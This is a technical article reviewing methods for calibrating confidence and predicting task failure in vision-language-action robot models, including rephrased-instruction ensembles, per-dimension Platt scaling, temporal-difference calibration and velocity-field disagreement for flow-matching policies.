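The ECE can be misleading on its own. Using the highest token probability as the confidence, instead of the average, lowers UniVLA's ECE from 0.123 to 0.049, averaged over the four suites. But UniVLA fails in only 4.4% of trials, so a confidence of 1 in every trial would give an ECE of 0.044. The highest token probability was probably close to 1 in nearly every trial. For OpenVLA, which fails much more often, the same change raises the ECE from 0.170 to 0.251.

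### Calibration improves until about halfway

A robot that can wait before reporting its confidence may give a better estimate. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on Spatial, Object and Goal, and measured calibration at 100 points in each rollout, from start to end. In all six cases, both the ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about 50% of the rollout, then levelled off or returned towards their starting values. The gap in confidence between successful and failed rollouts was also usually widest near the middle. UniVLA showed the same rise and fall.

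The decline late in a rollout fits the example of the broken mug. Once the robot has failed irreversibly, the chance of completing the task is 0, but the model can still assign high probability to its next action.

When confidence was averaged over all steps so far, the Brier score kept improving until the end, but the ECE generally got worse. Averaging gave failed rollouts relatively lower confidence, which separated them better from successes. It also squeezed all the values into a narrow, high range, so even the rollouts with the lowest averages had high confidence, although almost all of those low-average rollouts failed.

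The timing of the best moment is uncertain because Zollo and Zemel measured progress as a percentage of each rollout's final length. If a success takes 100 steps and a failure runs to a limit of 300, the 50% mark compares step 50 of the success with step 150 of the failure. By then the failed robot may have been stuck for a while. The 50% mark also can't be located while a robot is working, because the rollout's final length isn't known yet. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge this and suggest estimating progress from elapsed time or camera images.

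Zollo and Zemel also sketch a rule for using this result, which would stop the robot only if its confidence fell into the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and it was about to touch something. In one rollout of "put the wine bottle on the rack", confidence started low, rose and then dropped sharply before the robot knocked the bottle over, so the rule could have stopped it in time. In another, confidence also started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would have wrongly interrupted a third rollout, which succeeded although confidence dropped during the grasp. These are selected examples in which they judged the distance to the bottle themselves, so the examples don't show how often the rule would help.

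### Averaging over rephrased instructions

A VLA's confidence can change when the instruction changes from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", even though the task is the same. Zollo and Zemel treat this variation as noise and average it out. GPT-4o-mini writes $r = 20$ versions of the instruction, the VLA computes a confidence $c_t^{(i)}$ for each, and the result is

$$c_t^{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} c_t^{(i)}.$$

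The robot still follows the original instruction and discards the actions that the other versions produce.

| Model and suite | ECE, original | ECE, 20 versions | Brier score, original | Brier score, 20 versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
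| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

*Results from Zollo and Zemel.*

The ECE falls by 40% for OpenVLA on Spatial and Object, close to what a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. The gains are small for NORA and UniVLA, and MolmoAct gets very slightly worse. The negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident failures most heavily, improves in every case. For OpenVLA, the gains persisted with two other ways of asking GPT-4o-mini for the versions, and using more versions generally helped.

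The Brier scores improve much less than the ECE, which suggests that the method mostly moves confidence closer to the average success rate and does little to separate successes from failures. With OpenVLA on Object, the score is now 0.1046, slightly better than the 0.1056 from always predicting the average success rate. The method beats that baseline in only three of the twelve combinations that Zollo and Zemel tested, including those with compressed models, and never by more than about 0.001.

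It is also unclear what the average measures, because most of the 20 values describe the model's confidence in movements that the robot doesn't make. The first action from a rephrased instruction matched the one from the original instruction in all six motion dimensions only 13% of the time on Spatial and 43% on Object. The average difference on Spatial was 0.045 on a scale from −1 to 1, or nearly six of OpenVLA's bins. The gripper command agreed more than 99% of the time. The values from rephrased instructions may still indicate how hard the task is, which would explain why they help.

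Huang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a modified OpenVLA. Before the first movement, plain token probability had an ECE of 0.212, while averaging it over rephrased instructions gave 0.036. But they also rescaled the average using labelled rollouts and don't describe rescaling the plain probability, so rephrasing may account for only part of the improvement. They note that the averaged values were close together and that rescaling moved them near the overall success rate. The rescaled values' Brier score of 0.170 supports this, since always predicting the success rate of 77.7% would give at most 0.173.

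In Zollo and Zemel's setup, the averaged score took 713 milliseconds, compared with 65 for the plain one. They expect little delay if the hardware can process all the versions in parallel. A 0.7-second wait matters little if it happens once, before the robot starts, but it would be a problem at every step.

### Recalibrating each degree of freedom separately

The rescaling that Huang and colleagues used is Platt scaling, a standard correction for a model that is consistently too confident or not confident enough. It takes labelled trials and fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so that

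$$g(c) = \sigma(\alpha c + \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

predicts the outcomes as well as possible. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -8.5$, a raw confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.62 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.38. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the order of the trials stays the same, so Platt scaling can repair calibration but can't improve the AUROC.

Zollo and Zemel found that the degrees of freedom need different corrections. They treated the token probability for each one as a forecast of task success and computed its ECE. Within a single model and suite, the values differed by up to a factor of two, and no degree of freedom was consistently the best or worst. They therefore fit a separate pair of numbers for each one before averaging:

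$$\tilde c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma\Bigl(\alpha_d \max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)} + \beta_d\Bigr).$$

Suppose only two degrees of freedom matter. In trial A, the gripper token has a probability of 0.99 and the vertical-motion token 0.61. In trial B, these values are swapped. Both trials average 0.8, so ordinary Platt scaling gives them the same confidence. If the gripper has $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = -6$, and vertical motion has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -0.5$, trial A gets $(0.87+0.67)/2 = 0.77$ and trial B gets $(0.25+0.81)/2 = 0.53$. A low gripper probability now reduces confidence much more than a low vertical-motion probability. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, scaling each degree of freedom separately can change how the trials rank by confidence.

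Zollo and Zemel tested separate scaling with MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA on Spatial and Goal. They fit the scaling parameters on a random fifth of the trials, measured the ECE on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Separate scaling consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling and the other standard corrections they tried, in some cases by almost 20%. The method needs each token to belong to a particular degree of freedom, so it doesn't work for UniVLA or NORA.

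The method fits 14 numbers, two for each of seven degrees of freedom, using a fifth of the 500 trials. For OpenVLA on Spatial, those 100 trials include only about 17 failures. The gain on held-out trials shows that overfitting didn't cancel the benefit, but those trials came from the same ten tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the numbers would suit a new task, where the gripper might matter less.

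### Learning the chance of success from outcomes

Platt scaling adjusts one confidence value at a time. *Temporal Difference Calibration*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, trains a network to update the chance of success throughout a rollout. With $h_t$ for everything observed up to step $t$ and $f(h_t)$ for the network's estimate, the paper defines a sequential Brier score,

$$BS(f,t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(h_t)-Y)^2\bigr],$$

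which compares the estimate at each step with the final outcome.

To find the best possible estimate, fix the history $h_t$ and expand the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-Y)^2 \mid h_t\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h_t) + \bigl(f - P(Y=1\mid h_t)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $f$, so the error is lowest when $f$ equals the probability of success given the history. In reinforcement learning, the value function of a policy is the expected total reward from the current point onwards under that policy. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is its probability of success. So the ideal confidence is the value function of the robot's policy, and it would be higher for a more skilful robot in the same scene.

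This result allows researchers to borrow methods for estimating value functions. One is temporal-difference training, which uses the outcome as the target only for the last estimate in a rollout:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f(h_t)-f^-(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f(h_T)-Y\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f^-$ is a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while, so that the targets don't shift with every update.

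In an example rollout, the robot approaches a mug, grips it firmly, and then lets it slip and fails. The network's estimates at these three stages are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The table shows what happens if training moves each estimate halfway to its target.

| Step | Estimate | Trained towards the outcome (0) | Trained towards the next estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching the mug | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
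| Gripping it | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Letting it slip | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Training towards the outcome lowers all three estimates, including the one for the approach, even though the slip came later. Temporal-difference training raises the estimate for the approach because the approach led to a good grip. With either method, repeated training on this rollout alone would eventually bring every estimate to 0. But if most firm grips in the data lead to success, those rollouts keep the second estimate high, and temporal-difference training raises the estimate for the approach towards it. The drawback is that temporal-difference training fits early estimates to later ones, which may be wrong.

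Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, also has its minimum at the true probability of success, so the theorem alone is not a reason to prefer temporal-difference training. Any advantage would have to come from learning better from a limited number of rollouts, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Results against fixed token scores

For OpenVLA, the network receives the ten highest token probabilities for each degree of freedom at every step, which contain much more information than the average probability of the selected tokens. The table gives Brier scores on tasks the network didn't train on.

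| Robot model and setting | Constant at the overall success rate | Best of five fixed token scores | Token network, cross-entropy | Token network, temporal-difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA (Wang), LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.330 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
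| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

*Averages over 21 splits from *Temporal Difference Calibration*; lower is better. The first column is $p(1-p)$ for the overall success rate, so it is only approximate for a particular split. "UniVLA (Wang)" is a model by Wang and colleagues that uses FAST tokens and shares only its name with the UniVLA in Zollo and Zemel's study.*

The temporal-difference network has a lower Brier score than the best fixed score in every setting, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The fixed scores are entropies and negative log-probabilities, which the paper uses directly as probabilities of failure even though they were never meant to be. For Wang's UniVLA, the highest negative log-probability has a Brier score of 0.90 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on every split, as one would expect from a score that predicts certain failure in every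 rollout of a robot that succeeds 91% of the time. Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, would have removed much of this error and made a fairer baseline.

The constant is harder to beat. The temporal-difference network beats it clearly in three settings and slightly on the Franka arm. With Wang's UniVLA, the network does worse than the constant, at 0.107 against about 0.085, even though its AUROC is 0.70. There, the network ranks rollouts fairly well, but its probabilities are inaccurate on new tasks.

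Temporal-difference training improves on cross-entropy in all five settings. The gain is 0.009 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and 0.152 on the WidowX arm, where the cross-entropy network did much worse than the constant. The two kinds of network do about equally well at the start of a rollout, and the advantage of temporal-difference training tends to grow as the rollout continues.

The results are less consistent for networks that read the robot model's hidden states. For a simple network without memory, temporal-difference training made the probabilities more accurate on average (a lower Brier score) in five of six settings, but made the network worse at telling failures from successes (a lower AUROC) in all six. Tuning may have contributed to this, because the researchers tuned the temporal-difference networks for Brier score and *SAFE*'s original detectors for AUROC.

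In one OpenVLA rollout, the robot successfully put two cans in a basket. The estimated chance of failure rose when the arm got stuck over the basket with the first can, fell after it recovered, and rose again as it reached for the second. A forecast for the whole task should behave this way, though this is only one example.

### What data and labels the training needs

The network needs complete rollouts from the same robot model, each with one label for success or failure. Nobody has to mark individual steps or supply the correct actions. For LIBERO-10, the researchers trained on 210 rollouts of seven tasks. They used 250 rollouts for the WidowX arm and 450 for the Franka arm.

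The data must include enough failures. In a test on LIBERO-10 with a network that reads hidden states, cutting the failed rollouts to 30% lowered the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.770, and cutting them to 10% lowered it to 0.595. The Brier score hardly changed at 30% but rose from 0.097 to 0.135 at 10%. (The paper attributes this test to π0-FAST, but the figures for the full data are identical to the paper's results for π0.) The rollouts should also come from the same robot. On the WidowX arm, the OpenVLA network from LIBERO-10 ranked rollouts barely better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.413, far worse than always predicting 50%.

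More detailed labels can help a detector raise an alarm in time. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, annotators marked when each failed rollout went wrong, and the researchers trained a detector only on hidden states from before that moment. At the same false-alarm rate, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the best other trained detector. The researchers argue that training on later steps teaches a detector to recognise failures that have already happened.

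Those later steps are useful, however, for training a network to estimate a calibrated chance of success. After the mug has broken, the correct estimate is 0, and a network can learn this only from rollouts that continue past the mistake.

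## What can be measured when the robot model outputs no action tokens?

Action-token scores require a model that picks its actions from a vocabulary. π0, SmolVLA and many other recent VLAs generate actions by flow matching, so they have no action-token probabilities. Researchers have instead computed entropy and perplexity from the language model inside the VLA. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) tested such scores on SmolVLA and found almost no relation to which tasks the robot could do. Measuring how much two copies of the robot model disagree worked much better, but it requires training a second copy.

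### From random noise to an action chunk

Training starts with a demonstrated action chunk $x_1$. The training program draws a chunk of random noise $x_0$ and a random number $s$ between 0 and 1, called the flow time, and mixes the two chunks:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,x_1.$$

As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the demonstration, with constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network receives the mixture, the flow time and the observation $o$, and outputs a velocity $v_s(x_s, o)$. Training minimises the squared error

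$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|v_s(x_s,o)-(x_1-x_0)\bigr\|^2.$$

Many combinations of noise and demonstration can produce the same mixture. The best possible output is therefore the average velocity over all of them.

A working robot has no demonstration to mix in. It draws new noise and follows the learned velocities in small steps:

$$x_{s+\delta} = x_s + \delta\,v_s(x_s,o).$$

Römer and colleagues use ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$.

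Suppose a movement consists of a single number, and half of the demonstrations approach a mug from the left (−1) and half from the right (+1). A perfectly trained network would output

$$v_s(x) = \frac{\tanh\bigl(s\,x/(1-s)^2\bigr)-x}{1-s}.$$

The table follows two starting values through the ten steps.

| Flow time | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
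| Noise of −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

Early on, both values move towards the middle because the network can't yet predict which approach the noise will lead to. Later they separate, and each ends at a valid approach. The starting noise alone determines which one the robot takes.

A chunk of 50 actions with seven degrees of freedom contains 350 numbers, and each step changes all of them at once. There is no list of candidates to score, so *SAFE* reports no token scores for π0, although it reports the variance of sampled actions as one of its baselines.

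### The density exists but is expensive to compute

A flow-matching model does define a probability density over chunks. If nearby chunks spread apart as they follow the velocity field, the density around them falls, and if they converge, it rises. The exact relation is

$$\ln p_1(x_1) = \ln p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_s(x_s,o)\,ds, \qquad \nabla\!\cdot v = \sum_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

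The divergence of the velocity is a sum of one derivative for each number in the chunk. For 350 numbers and ten steps, computing it takes 3,500 derivative calculations through a large network, while generating the chunk takes only ten evaluations of the velocity. Römer and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical in high dimensions. Randomised estimates of the divergence take less computation but add noise to the score.

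Even an exact density would be hard to interpret. Its value depends on the units, much as token entropy depends on the width of the bins. Measuring positions in millimetres instead of centimetres lowers the log-density by 2.3 for each position value, or 345 for all 150 in the chunk. The density's entropy would also rise whenever the demonstrations contained several good ways to do the task, so it would still mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

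### Scoring the language backbone instead

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* reports token scores for π0. This model has a vision-language backbone, which includes the language model Gemma-2B, and a separate "action expert" with 300 million parameters, which generates the movement. The researchers took five tokens from Gemma's output layer for text, called the language head, and averaged the scores over them. Each token was chosen from a vocabulary of 257,152.

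π0 doesn't decode these five tokens into actions. The study's background section describes the diffusion stage as refining an initial action prediction, and if π0 worked that way, the tokens might be a rough draft of the movement. But the study's own appendix explains that π0's action expert starts from random noise, so there is no draft. OpenVLA's seven tokens, by contrast, are the action itself. The same formula therefore measures different things in the two models, although the study treats the scores as a single family.

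The score may still be related to how well the robot performs, because the action expert uses the backbone's internal representation of the scene. If the backbone misinterprets an image, the error could affect both the text probabilities and the movement. The connection is indirect, though, and π0's token entropy correlated at most moderately with poor execution.

Römer and colleagues use SmolVLA's backbone in a different way. They score its input, which consists of image tokens, the robot's state and the words of the instruction. At each position in this input, the language head gives probabilities for the next token. Their entropy score averages the entropy over all $S$ positions:

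$$u_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{m=1}^{S}\sum_{z}\psi_m(z)\ln\psi_m(z),$$

where $\psi_m(z)$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $z$ at position $m$. At the image positions this closely resembles the image entropy in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, and it has the same weakness, since the next image token is not a word.

The perplexity score uses only the instruction and measures how well the backbone predicts the user's words. An instruction whose four tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 3.8. If a rarer word such as "moka" lowers the third probability to 0.02, the perplexity rises to 6.7, even if the robot has practised with the moka pot hundreds of times.

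SmolVLA doesn't use its language head to generate actions, as Römer and colleagues note. Replacing the head's weights with random numbers would change both scores without changing how the robot moves. The scores also don't depend on the noise from which the action expert starts, so they are the same whether that noise leads the robot to approach the mug from the left or the right. They can correlate with success only if scenes or instructions that are hard for the text model to predict also happen to be hard for the robot.

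### Measuring disagreement between velocity fields

Römer and colleagues' own method compares several copies of the robot model. With $M$ copies and $p_i$ for the distribution over actions from copy $i$, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is approximately

$$I = H\Bigl[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} p_i\Bigr] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} H[p_i].$$

This measure subtracts the average entropy of the copies' individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. The table shows the calculation for two copies that choose whether to grasp a mug by the handle or the rim.

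| Probability of the handle, in each copy | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the copies | Epistemic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the top row, both copies have learned that either grasp works. Entropy is as high as it can be with two options, but more demonstrations would not reduce it. The middle row has the same average prediction, but the copies learned different things from the same data. That suggests the data didn't determine which grasps work, and more demonstrations could help.

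For flow matching, computing these entropies would again require the density. Römer and colleagues replace the epistemic part with an upper limit, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between pairs of copies, and then prove a formula that needs only the velocities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_s}\bigl\|v_s^{(1)}(x_s,o)-v_s^{(2)}(x_s,o)\bigr\|^2\,ds,$$

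where $x_s$ comes from the first copy. The proof tracks how the KL divergence grows. At $s=0$ it is zero because both copies start from the same noise distribution. It then grows at a rate that depends on the difference between the two velocities and the difference between the slopes of the two log-densities. For the straight-line mixtures used in training, the velocity determines the slope, so the difference in slopes is just $s/(1-s)$ times the difference in velocities. The expensive divergence drops out.

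We can check the integral on two copies that have learned normal distributions with variance 1 and means a distance $m$ apart. It gives $m^2/2$, the textbook answer.

Velocity-field disagreement, or VFD, computes this with $N$ steps and averages over all pairs of copies:

$$\mathrm{VFD}(o) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\bigl\|v^{(i)}_{s_\ell}(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell},o)-v^{(j)}_{s_\ell}(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell},o)\bigr\|^2.$$

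The weight $s/(1-s)$ is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last of ten steps, so disagreement counts most when the chunk is nearly finished. The last step has almost half of the total weight.

The result is best treated as a ranking score, not as an amount of uncertainty. In the middle row of the table, the average KL divergence between the two different copies is 1.76, nearly five times the epistemic part of 0.368. The proof also assumes that each velocity field exactly equals the average it is trained to match, but a real network only approximates that average.

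### Why several good grasps don't raise the disagreement

VFD evaluates both copies at the same points along the same path. In the mug example, where the robot can approach from the left or the right, noise of −0.3 sends the first copy to the left. If both copies have learned both approaches perfectly, the second copy outputs the same velocity at every point on that path, so VFD is 0 even though the entropy over the two approaches is still 0.693.

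Now suppose the second copy has learned only the approach from the right. At flow time 0.8, the movement has reached −0.58. The first copy's velocity there is −2.1, towards the left approach, and the second copy's is 7.9, towards the right. The squared difference is 100, and VFD multiplies it by 4.

Comparing finished actions can miss this distinction. Action-L2, one of the alternatives that Römer and colleagues test, samples action chunks from each copy with independent noise and averages the distances between them. Two identical copies would go to opposite sides of the mug half the time, 2 units apart, so their average distance would be 1 even though they have learned the same thing.

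Römer and colleagues illustrate the same property with artificial data. Every input has two clusters of correct outputs, and the training inputs all lie in a ring. VFD across five copies of the model was high for inputs away from the ring, where there was no training data, and closely resembled the actual gap between the learned and true distributions.

However, the copies can agree on a wrong action. For the large robot models, Römer and colleagues fine-tune every copy from the same pretrained checkpoint, using the same demonstrations in a different order, so the copies may share the checkpoint's visual errors.

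### How the scores rank tasks

The main comparison uses the ten tasks of LIBERO-10. Römer and colleagues computed each score from the first observation of a task, before the robot moved, and correlated it with the success rate across tasks. They repeated this over 15 rounds of fine-tuning on randomly chosen demonstrations. The correlation measures only how well a score ranks the tasks, although they call it calibration.

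The three robot models are SmolVLA (550 million parameters), X-VLA (900 million) and FastWAM (6 billion), which builds on a video-generation model.

| Score | Needs a second copy | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy over the input | No | 0.10 | – | – |
| Perplexity of the instruction | No | −0.04 | – | – |
| Entropy of sampled movements (ACE) | No | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
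| Distance between sampled actions (Action-L2) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Variance between copies, same noise (GU) | Yes | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| VFD | Yes | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

*Spearman correlation with the sign reversed, so 1 means that success falls steadily as uncertainty rises. Averages over fine-tuning rounds and three training runs, from Römer and colleagues. A dash means that the score does not directly apply.*

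Entropy and perplexity are no better than a random ordering. Their standard deviations over the three runs are 0.12 and 0.09, so neither value differs clearly from zero. One would expect this from scores computed by a part of the model that doesn't generate the action. Fine-tuning on a task can raise the success rate without making the task's instruction more predictable.

The result is evidence against scoring the input of a flow-based model. It is not evidence against token entropy in general, because Römer and colleagues tested the two backbone scores only on SmolVLA, which outputs no action tokens. ACE is more similar to action-token entropy. It samples many action chunks from one copy of the model, sorts their positions into a grid and computes the entropy over the grid cells. ACE ranks SmolVLA's tasks better than either backbone score does, but it ranks some of FastWAM's tasks in the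 wrong order.

For SmolVLA, all three scores that use a second copy beat all three that don't, so much of the benefit seems to come from having another trained model to compare with. The velocity formula beats the next-best score, GU, by 0.05 to 0.17. GU starts both copies from the same noise and measures how far apart their finished actions are.

The setup favours scores that detect unfamiliar tasks. Before the fine-tuning rounds, the training data included only three of the ten tasks. Römer and colleagues included those three because the models otherwise started with no successes. In early rounds, a score could do well just by separating the three familiar tasks from the rest. This is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty, but it is easier than predicting which of two attempts at the same task will fail.

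Another test with SmolVLA changed only the wording of the instructions, for example from "Put both moka pots on the stove" to "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". Of the scores compared, VFD rose most consistently as success fell, so it also responds to uncertainty from language.

### Detecting failures during a rollout

Römer and colleagues also computed VFD before every new chunk and raised an alarm when VFD exceeded a threshold. They set each task's threshold with conformal prediction, using only 10 or 20 successful rollouts. They tested this on a simulated agent that pushes a T-shaped block (Push-T), SmolVLA on altered LIBERO-10 scenes (LIBERO-Plus), and SmolVLA on a real Franka arm with new objects in the background.

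| Detector | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm | Failures caught, real arm | Successes flagged, real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 4% | 17% |
| ACE | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 22% | 15% |
| RND-OE | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 98% | 60% |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 90% | 51% |
| VFD | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 60% | 13% |

*The first three columns of numbers give balanced accuracy. RND-OE and logpZO measure how unfamiliar an observation is compared with the training data. Results from Römer and colleagues.*

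VFD's average balanced accuracy is 72%, 8 percentage points above logpZO, the best alternative on average. Against the best alternative in each setting, the gap is 9 points on Push-T, 4 on LIBERO-Plus and 3 on the real arm. VFD's advantage is partly that it is the only method that doesn't do badly in any setting.

On the real arm, the detectors that look for unfamiliar observations flagged at least half of the successful rollouts. SmolVLA often succeeded despite a pan or a piece of fruit in the background, and VFD flagged far fewer of those successes. But VFD missed 40% of the failures, and its alarms came about halfway through the task on average, much later than logpZO's. On the task of putting a Lego block in a drawer and closing it, VFD detected only 30% of the failures, and logpZO was more accurate (0.71 against 0.60).

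The false-alarm rate also exceeded its target in altered scenes. The thresholds should have limited false alarms to about 10% of successes, but VFD flagged 34% on LIBERO-Plus. The calibration rollouts came from unaltered scenes, so the conformal guarantee didn't apply.

Failed rollouts may have been easier to flag because they run longer, and Römer and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. The effect is probably modest. If a success involves 10 predictions and a failure 21, a random score with a 10% false-alarm rate would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.55, well below 0.79.

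VFD beat the other detectors in this experiment, which did not include token entropy or perplexity. The experiment also left out *SAFE*'s trained detectors, because those need examples of failure.

### What the second copy costs

In the real-arm experiment, SmolVLA took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Römer and colleagues save time by evaluating the second copy only at points the acting copy has already computed. The second copy still has to process the images and instruction itself.

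| What the monitor compares | Flow times checked | Chunks sampled | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total, relative to no monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four copies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| Two copies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| Two copies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| One copy and a version with random noise in its weights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms | 1.17× |

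The robot carried out 15 actions per chunk at 15 actions per second, so it needed a new chunk every second. Even four copies of the model fit within that one-second limit, though a model with ten times as many parameters might not.

The method in the last row doesn't require training a second copy. The researchers added fixed random noise to the trained model's weights and measured how much the velocities changed. They searched over many noise levels, but accuracy stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 across a range of them, so the result doesn't depend on a single noise level.

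The Laplace approximation is a more established way to avoid a full second copy of the model. It estimates which other weights would fit the training data about as well. Römer and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, and it still took about five hours per checkpoint. Fine-tuning a second copy took 30 minutes per round, and the resulting VFD scores ranked tasks much better than the Laplace approximation did.

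### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

If VFD measures what a model has not learned, demonstrations should help most where VFD is high. Römer and colleagues tested this with SAVE, a procedure that uses VFD to choose what a human expert should demonstrate next.

In each round, SAVE computes VFD for a set of possible starting scenes and averages it for each task. It then draws tasks at random, with probabilities proportional to the average raised to a power $\tau$. With $\tau = 2.5$, a task with twice the average VFD of another is 5.7 times as likely to be drawn. For each task drawn, SAVE selects the starting scene with the highest VFD for a new demonstration. Both copies then train on a mixture of old and new data. The robot doesn't have to attempt any tasks during selection, because computing VFD requires only the first observation.

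On the real arm, SmolVLA reached an average success of 47% after 150 demonstrations chosen by SAVE, compared with 39% for the best alternative with the same number. The tasks were placing a bowl, stacking bowls and the Lego drawer, with partial credit for completed stages. Each evaluation used 30 rollouts, so the 8-point difference equals two to three successful rollouts.

In simulation, SAVE with VFD also came out ahead for every robot model:

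| Robot model and benchmark | Random choice | Best alternative | SAVE with VFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model trained from scratch, Push-T | 46.3% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | 52.6% | 61.0% | 66.1% |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-10 | 45.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-10 | 64.8% | 71.6% | 74.8% |

*Average success over the last three rounds of fine-tuning, from Römer and colleagues.*

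With SmolVLA, SAVE needed 22% fewer demonstrations with VFD than with GU to reach the same success rate, and 50% fewer than with random choice. Only the Push-T experiment had enough training runs for a statistical test, and VFD beat GU in nine of ten runs there.

VFD's advantage over GU depends on $\tau$. Römer and colleagues tried five values for each score with SmolVLA and reported the one with the highest final success on the same tasks. Final success was 64.0% with GU and 59.2% with VFD at $\tau = 1$, but 60.1% with GU and 67.1% with VFD at $\tau = 2.5$. Someone using SAVE on a new robot would have to choose $\tau$ without knowing which value works best.

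On the real arm, random choice was the second-best method overall, ahead of SAVE with GU. An uncertainty score that works in simulation can therefore be worse than random choice at allocating an expert's time on hardware.

Most of SAVE's gain comes from choosing tasks, which raised SmolVLA's success by 11.1 points over picking them uniformly. Choosing the starting scene added another 3.4 points. This is consistent with VFD identifying gaps in learning, but a score that only identified difficult tasks might produce a similar gain. VFD could also miss some difficult tasks because it uses only the first observation. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a scene can look simple and still be hard for the robot, for example when success depends on how objects slide and press against each other.
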